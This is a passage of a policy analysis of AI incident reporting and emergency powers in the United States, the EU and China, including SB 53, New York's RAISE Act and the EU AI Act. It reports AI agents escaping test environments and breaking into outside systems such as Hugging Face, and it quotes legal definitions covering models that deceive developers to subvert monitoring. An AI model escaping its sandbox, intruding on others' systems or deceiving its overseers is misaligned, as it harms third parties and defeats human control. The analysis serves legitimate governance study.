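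Practice 9 asks developers to notify the government. According to Hoefer, the guidance gives companies a way to tell all three agencies about their incidents and near misses, and it expects far more than an email to Washington. A company that followed the earlier practices could supply a sequence of events, a cause and a list of failed safeguards. NIST could use these to revise its standards, the NSA to protect national security systems, and CISA to warn operators of critical infrastructure. Near misses are valuable for the same purposes, because a sixth company may not catch a fault that five others each caught in time.

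But a company that ignores practice 9 breaks no federal rule, and the guidance doesn't settle how to report events that Michael's process also covers. If an agent escapes a test and breaks into a hospital supplier, the developer could reasonably report to the Pentagon under one scheme and to three other agencies under the other. Somebody in the government would then have to notice that the reports describe the same event. A single point of contact would easily fix this.

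In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants, and it published the findings on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, which includes updating its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. Clarifying responsibility is hard to do without legislation because NIST can describe a division of responsibility but cannot impose one.

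### Candour and liability

A useful incident report creates legal risk for the company that writes it, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI has shown. In mid-November the task force tried to reduce that risk by advising federal agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The most detailed account, the software company Emergent's news item *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, relies on an unnamed administration official. Officials reportedly told agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. Agencies could extend the limits beyond the first year.

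This was a big change from October, when the same task force had threatened companies that reported late. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government can promise leniency to companies that come forward and harsher treatment to those that don't, as tax authorities often do. But the threat requires a legal duty to report, and the federal government has not created one. Without it, a company may prefer to stay silent even if reporting would bring lenient treatment.

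*White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House issued a broader instruction on 7 December. It told regulatory agencies to immediately review their policies on cyber vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage companies to share information. The instruction concerns cybersecurity, and Emergent likewise describes the November advice as an easing of "cyber liability policies". Relief framed this way would fit an agent that breaks into a company's servers, but it fits the visa applications poorly, because the model filled in a public form and nobody's security failed. If agencies follow the wording closely, companies will have the least protection for the control incidents that existing cyber reporting does not cover.

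The task force's advice does not bind state attorneys general, and California sued OpenAI within days of it. It does not stop private lawsuits either, so a company's report to federal regulators may still be used as evidence against it in those cases. The relief therefore protects companies much less than the word "liability" suggests, and I doubt it will change what they disclose about incidents in which somebody was seriously hurt.

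Opponents object that when a regulator agrees not to act, the people harmed lose an investigator with powers they lack and may never learn that an AI system was involved. Some Democrats in Congress want to move in the opposite direction. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill from October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Easier lawsuits would give developers more reason to prevent harm, but also more reason to keep written records to a minimum after harm occurs.

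American aviation handles this conflict better than either proposal does. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can prove the facts in other ways. A similar system for AI could protect reports of near misses and analyses of causes without limiting victims' ability to seek compensation. To qualify for protection, a company would need to have told the victims, because people cannot sue over an incident they have never heard of.

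Independent investigation is also central to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI. GovAI argues that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws when the recent incidents happened, but the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The task force's liability advice addresses only the second recommendation, and even candid reports would rely on the company's own account unless someone else checked them.

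### The 2025 proposal for a mandatory regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a compulsory federal system before any of these incidents occurred. The proposal is modelled on aviation, civilian nuclear power and dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons). In all three fields, the government treats a failure inside a private organisation as a possible threat to the country. For instance, the operator of an American nuclear plant must tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency.

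Under the proposed regime, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. It could then obtain the information it needed to investigate the cause, and would help improve the developer's safety and security procedures.

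This definition avoids much of the argument about harm. Suppose a developer claims that its agents cannot reach the internet from a test environment, and one of them does. The developer must report the event because it weakens the claim, even if the agent did no damage. The definition's weakness is that the company writes the claims. A company that expected to report every contradiction would have good reason to write a vague case that is hard to contradict. The agency would need the power to reject poor cases and staff who could recognise them.

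Another problem is that the proposal requires a national security case only before public deployment. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so its developer would have had no case for it and therefore no claims that the attack could weaken. Extending the requirement to powerful models in internal use would close this gap, but it would bring the government into research much earlier than companies would like.

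Experience with ordinary cyberattacks suggests that a mandatory regime would also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law can't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline and then expected to finish in September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It will put the duty to report on the victim of an attack rather than on the developer whose agent carried it out.

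Voluntary guidance has the advantage of speed, since three agencies produced theirs within about three months of the Hugging Face attack. It is probably sensible to use the guidance now and base legislation on what the reports reveal. The risk is that companies report only the easy cases, so the difficult ones remain unknown and Congress concludes that the system works.

### Emergency shutdown powers

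Neither the task force's demand nor the ten practices would let a federal official order a developer to stop a model. Practice 6 calls for companies to shut down undesired activity, but they decide when. The 2025 proposal goes only a little further. It would have an agency coordinate containment, but the agency would still need a company's cooperation unless a statute let it give orders.

Members of Congress have put more effort into controlling the release of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market,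 but it is poorly suited to stopping agents already running inside a company. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, Law360 reported.

Any emergency power needs a standard for what evidence should trigger it. Confirmed harm is the easiest standard to defend in court but the least useful in a fast-moving incident. Test results arrive much earlier, but a model that can break into a network in a test may never do so in use, and shutting down every capable model would shut down the whole industry. Observed behaviour lies between the two. An agent's escape from its test environment is evidence about both its abilities and the company's controls, even if it has not yet hurt anybody.

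Behaviour still needs interpreting. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, and a federal official with the same alert and less knowledge of the system might well have done the same. The evidence needed for an order should depend on how much harm a mistaken order would do. If a company has to pause one internal evaluation for a day, it loses some computing time, so an unexplained escape should be enough to justify the order. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks use could itself cause a severe incident, so the government should need strong evidence of imminent harm before ordering it.

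Civil libertarians and companies have reason to want limits as well. A power to turn off AI services at short notice could also be used against a rival's product or a tool that the government's critics rely on. Short time limits on orders, with a judge reviewing any extension, would reduce that danger without delaying the first response.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a measure of scale that only the largest training runs reach. As enacted, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

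- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

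A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

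Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The theft of model weights does not count until it leads to an injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. Only the rule on deception covers a dangerous event before it causes harm, and it requires proof that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

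A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, which could therefore learn of the most urgent incidents up to two weeks after a local police department, unless the police passed the warning on. Both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident.

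The office is still a good choice of recipient because it coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes and already knows how to reach hospitals, utilities and county governments at night. It has had less reason to employ people who can read an AI agent's logs. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so the office does not have to rely only on companies for reports. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they disclose a serious danger to the authorities, which could matter if staff know about an incident for weeks before their employer admits it.

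Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents. They must regularly send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from models in internal use. The state could learn of problems in a laboratory from these summaries before the problems meet the definition of an incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) found that US state legislation, the EU's code of practice and other recent rules were converging on published safety policies of this kind.

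The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failing to report or to follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry them more than the fine. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. This confidentiality helps companies report candidly, but it means victims and researchers will see only totals, not individual cases.

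In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argued in November that California's choices in implementing SB 53 would affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York had already borrowed heavily from the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to report a wider range of events than SB 53 does, including a model acting on its own initiative, the escape or theft of model weights, and the critical failure of a technical control. Developers would have had to report these events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it much closer to SB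 53.

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports, and the attorney general can sue companies that make false statements or fail to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

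A report filed within three days can be useful while an incident is still going on. But a company has some control over when it "determines" that something has happened, and an internal inquiry can take weeks. New York also lost more by narrowing the definition than it gained by shortening the deadline, because officials could have done more with a report on escaped weights after 15 days than with a prompt report on a disaster already in the news.

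*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes a different criticism of New York's new regulation, arguing that the danger no longer comes only from the largest developers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that ran on publicly available AI models and adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. If one of these caused an incident, frontier developers might not know about it. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting, so that people other than the developer can supply information. Lowering the size threshold alone would not achieve this, because the maker of a freely downloadable model usually cannot see what its users do with it.

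### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and the AI industry has long preferred a single national standard to separate state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

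Pre-emption would do the most damage if Congress removed the state duties and left federal reporting voluntary, because developers would then have no legal duty to report even a catastrophic incident to any American authority. A national law with a broad definition of an incident and a short reporting deadline would improve on both states' laws. Companies would file one report, and the federal government is better placed than California or New York to warn other countries.

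SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a report to California, if the federal reporting standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option and failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law. The office could in theory designate the ten key practices as such a standard, if it judged practice 9 strict enough. Developers that opted in would then be legally required to follow federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

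## European Union: mandatory reports and powers to act

Unlike US federal law, the European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to report serious incidents and lets a public body act on what it learns. For the most capable models, that body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies that make these models must already report serious incidents. A separate reporting duty covers AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring and power supply, but it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

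### The two duties to report

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal term for models capable enough to cause damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but Article 55 doesn't set a number of days.

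Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run a power grid, as well as AI built into products like medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred. Providers report to the AI Office instead when it is the enforcer, for instance when one company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident.

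Both articles rely on one definition, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes from Article 3(49). An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
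- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If a diagnostic tool misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result, the tool has contributed to the harm even though the doctor made the decision. The word "irreversible" narrows it, since engineers can usually restore a power grid or a payment network. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised this. Cyberattacks and escapes from a test environment are not on the list, so they count only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

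Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The announcement does not mention Article 73 by name, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has almost nothing to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect.

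### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns "without undue delay" into a timetable. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It is voluntary, so a provider can show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Commitment 9 sets deadlines that closely follow those of Article 73:

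| Result of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
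| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider has established a likely causal link, though the first report may be incomplete. Under Commitment 9, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that takes months to notice an incident does not miss the deadline by noticing late. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A five-day deadline would therefore have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

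The Code tries to make this less likely. Signatories commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and other outsiders where to report them. These measures might have helped with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, because the evidence was on a public website, but they would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

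The first report must give:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's role
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The last item would be the most useful in an emergency, because the developer may be the only one that knows how its model is likely to behave next. A company can leave gaps in its report if it records that it does not yet have the information.

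While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report that also analyzes the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describes any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin, but it must keep sending updates until then. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

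A near miss does not require its own incident report, but data on near misses can appear in a report on a related serious incident. Signatories must also give the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that explanation, they must update the report and share the new version within five business days of approving it. This resembles the American proposal to treat any event that weakens a company's safety case as an incident. But the Code sets only a "reasonable" time to complete the update, so the AI Office may learn of a near miss long after it happened.

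The Code also addresses companies' fear of incriminating themselves. One of its recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act also requires the AI Office to keep the information confidential. But the Commission can still fine a company over the events it reports, and a recital in a voluntary European code would not stop an American plaintiff from using the same facts.

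### Whether a cyberattack counts

The five-day deadline treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, although the Act's definition does not list such breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. Fischer and Presta write that Commission guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. A company could follow the Code by reporting every serious breach and still argue in court that it was not required to do so.

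OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover it, because nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Lawyers disagree about the best-documented incident of the year, so an engineer with five days to decide whether an incident is reportable will probably struggle too.

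OpenAI seems to have reported the Hugging Face incident but not those it considered even slightly less severe. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It also did not report the takeover of the German wiki. Euractiv infers that the company interprets the reporting duty narrowly, and adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

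Even so, the AI Office was better informed than most governments. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach a month after discovering it, in an email to a general public inbox. In the EU, a company knows which office to contact. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

### Guidance on Article 73 and overlapping reports

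The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, and asked for examples of how the reporting duty interacts with other reporting regimes (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns in high-risk systems. The duty is also meant to make providers, and to some extent users, accountable.

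Early warning depends on the businesses that use these systems, because they usually see the harm first. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* explains that such a business must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting duty falls on the business itself. The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which is sensible for a faulty hiring tool but would be far too slow for an agent spreading through a network.

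Several other EU laws may require reports about the same event:

| Law | Who reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity) | Operators of important services, such as hospitals and energy companies | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after one month |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements, for actively exploited flaws | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days of a fix |
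| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours |

The NIS2 deadlines come from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and those of the Cyber Resilience Act from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a German hospital's network and copies patient records. The hospital sends an early warning to the national cyber authority within a day and informs the data-protection regulator within three days. The developer, if it noticed anything, tells the AI Office within five days. The hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, and the developer may not know which hospital its agent entered, so even punctual and complete reports could be of little use until someone compares them.

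Article 73 removes some duplicate reporting. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices and many providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This reduces paperwork, but the AI regulator receives fewer reports and depends more on other regulators. Developers reporting under Article 55 cannot use the exception.

### What the Commission can do after a report

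Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, gain access to their models and evaluate them. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules or for refusing information or access. The maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

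A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, so the Commission does not have to wait for a company's report. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

Using these powers takes time and specialists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but cited estimates that hundreds of models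 would pass the training threshold within a few years.

The powers are also designed for products. The Commission could seek the withdrawal of a chatbot on sale in Europe that began giving out instructions for making a weapon, but if an unreleased model escaped from a test in San Francisco, there would be nothing on the European market to withdraw. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a company can respond to a restriction by claiming it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. But under the Act, the Commission can require such risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so in an emergency it would have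 to rely on the company to act first.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

When journalists asked in September about calls to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the first serious test of that claim.

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's breaches. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered outside evaluation,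 the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although some accounts describe this as an investigation. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or possibly January. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, so even a December start would come more than four months after the attack ended. That delay is reasonable for a legal inquiry, which has to be fair to the company and survive an appeal. But at that pace, the Commission can use these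 powers to punish a failure and perhaps prevent the next one, but can't do much to contain an incident while it is happening.

Timing is also a legal problem, because the companies already had duties under Article 55 in July but the Commission could not fine anyone until August. The companies could argue that it has no power to penalise them for what happened before August. That argument would be weaker for a failure that continued into August, such as a report that was still missing.

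### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what they were doing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. According to Gori, there is no agreement yet on how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model that its developer is still testing.

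The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The Code also applies to incidents throughout a model's life, and both companies signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach, and a court could decide that Article 55 did not apply to a model the company never sold.

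The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, with the aim of gathering reliable data. The escape probably does not meet this definition, even though it reached Hugging Face's real servers, because OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a sealed environment.

Bloomberg's sources describe a different approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. This looks more promising because it concerns the company's precautions rather than the status of a single test, although in October legal experts questioned whether the Act covers such failures. OpenAI's position would also be weaker for any model on sale in the EU at the time of the test, but that may not help the Commission much because GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part.

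Exempting research is reasonable because researchers could not work if they needed a regulator's approval for every experiment, and a university testing a small model poses little danger. But an incident reporting rule that covers only finished products makes little sense, because developers often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards. Lawmakers could exempt the experiment itself but require a report as soon as its effects reach somebody else's computers, which would keep the AI Office out of research that stays inside the laboratory.

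### Planning for a crisis

The AI Act specifies whom a company must inform about an incident, but not who would coordinate the response if it spread across several member states. The EU's established plan for digital emergencies is the Cyber Blueprint, a non-binding recommendation that member states adopted in June 2025. Under it, national cyber response teams exchange technical information, a network of senior officials called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response, and ministers make political decisions through the Council of the EU's general crisis arrangements. The EU would probably have to use this plan for a severe AI incident.

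The plan would work reasonably well if an AI agent attacked hospitals in two countries. EU law defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states, whatever the cause. The plan is poorly suited to incidents in which nobody has compromised a computer system, for instance if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Ministers could still use the general crisis arrangements, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the cyber teams would have little to contribute.

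The Commission has also prepared an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, it includes a campaign to help the maintainers of important open-source software fix its most serious flaws. This should leave agents with fewer flaws to exploit and would help people like the maintainer who turned away malicious code during the British test. In an emergency, though, the cyber teams would still need the developer's report from the AI Office and someone with the authority to have the agent stopped. If the agent was running on a company's servers in California, the EU would need the cooperation of that company or the US government.

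## China: AI in the national emergency plan

China's government has much more power than the EU's institutions to make companies, local authorities and network operators act in an emergency. In February 2025 it put AI on the list of dangers that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan. But the plan doesn't mention AI anywhere else, and China's detailed guidance on AI emergencies deals mainly with harmful content, leaked data and cyberattacks.

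### One entry on a monitoring list

The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), which replaced a version from 2005. The plan instructs local governments and ministries to monitor many subjects, including earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety, unusual financial activity, data security and AI security. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the AI entry can cover accidents as well as attacks.) Officials should look for early signs of an emergency in each area, share what they find, and recommend warnings or countermeasures.

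*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their November 2025 paper on emergency response, takes this entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is a lot to infer from a list that also includes plant pests and traffic conditions. Politburo study sessions provide better evidence. Three days after the plan came out, a session of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. In April, President Xi Jinping told another session that China needed systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The AI entry was therefore probably not an afterthought,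 though none of this shows how bad an emergency the leaders had in mind.

The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public-order incidents, and does not list AI under any of them. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the incident would probably count as an accident, because that category includes network and data security incidents as well as nuclear accidents. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, officials would presumably treat the result as a public health emergency or a crime. The plan's legal basis is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024), which covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society. Chinese officials can therefore act before anyone is injured, whereas California's reporting law mostly applies only after an injury.

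### Who would lead the response

In the most serious emergencies, the party leadership and the State Council make the decisions and can set up a national command body that includes ministries, the military and provincial leaders. The coordinating ministry depends on the type of emergency. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Office handles network, data and information security incidents. It is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, so it would be the natural choice to lead the response if an AI agent attacked computers.

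In the pathogen case, the National Health Commission would run the medical response and the Ministry of Public Security would deal with the crime. The plan does not specify who would order the developer to switch off the model. Grundy and Sadler saw the same problem in Australia, though in China a national command body could decide this quickly once its members had met.

The general plan has four grades of severity for most emergencies, four colours of public warning (red is the highest) and four levels of national response. Separate plans for particular hazards set the conditions that trigger each response level, and the general plan sets none for AI. Under the general plan, officials should raise the level decisively for rare, extreme events, which gives them some room to act on an AI emergency that no rule covers.

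Provincial leaders normally command the response to the two most severe grades of emergency, and cities and counties handle the rest. If an emergency crosses provincial borders, the provinces respond together or the next level of government takes over. This works for a flood, which starts in one place and spreads along a river. But an AI agent can attack computers in ten provinces within a minute, so the central government would have to skip most of these steps.

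The reporting rules are better suited to AI. An organisation that suffers an emergency must report it truthfully to the local authorities and send updates. Local authorities must immediately pass on reports of any event that could become major, whatever its current grade. This is close to what Gomez and colleagues recommend, since officials do not have to confirm the damage before reporting.

### The TC260 guide for AI services

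TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has produced a more specific guide for companies that provide generative AI services and for the government departments that handle their incidents. The committee opened a two-week consultation on a draft in December 2024 and adopted the final guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide is recommended practice, not law, but it supports binding rules on generative AI that China introduced in 2023.

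The guide has ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* groups them into three broader types:

- content security, such as a model producing illegal information or teaching hacking techniques
- data security, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data
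- cyberattacks on the AI service, including tampering with the model.

Providers grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Level 1 is the most severe, and Concordia gives the example of AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and can report Level 4 incidents routinely.

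| Stage | What providers should do |
|---|---|
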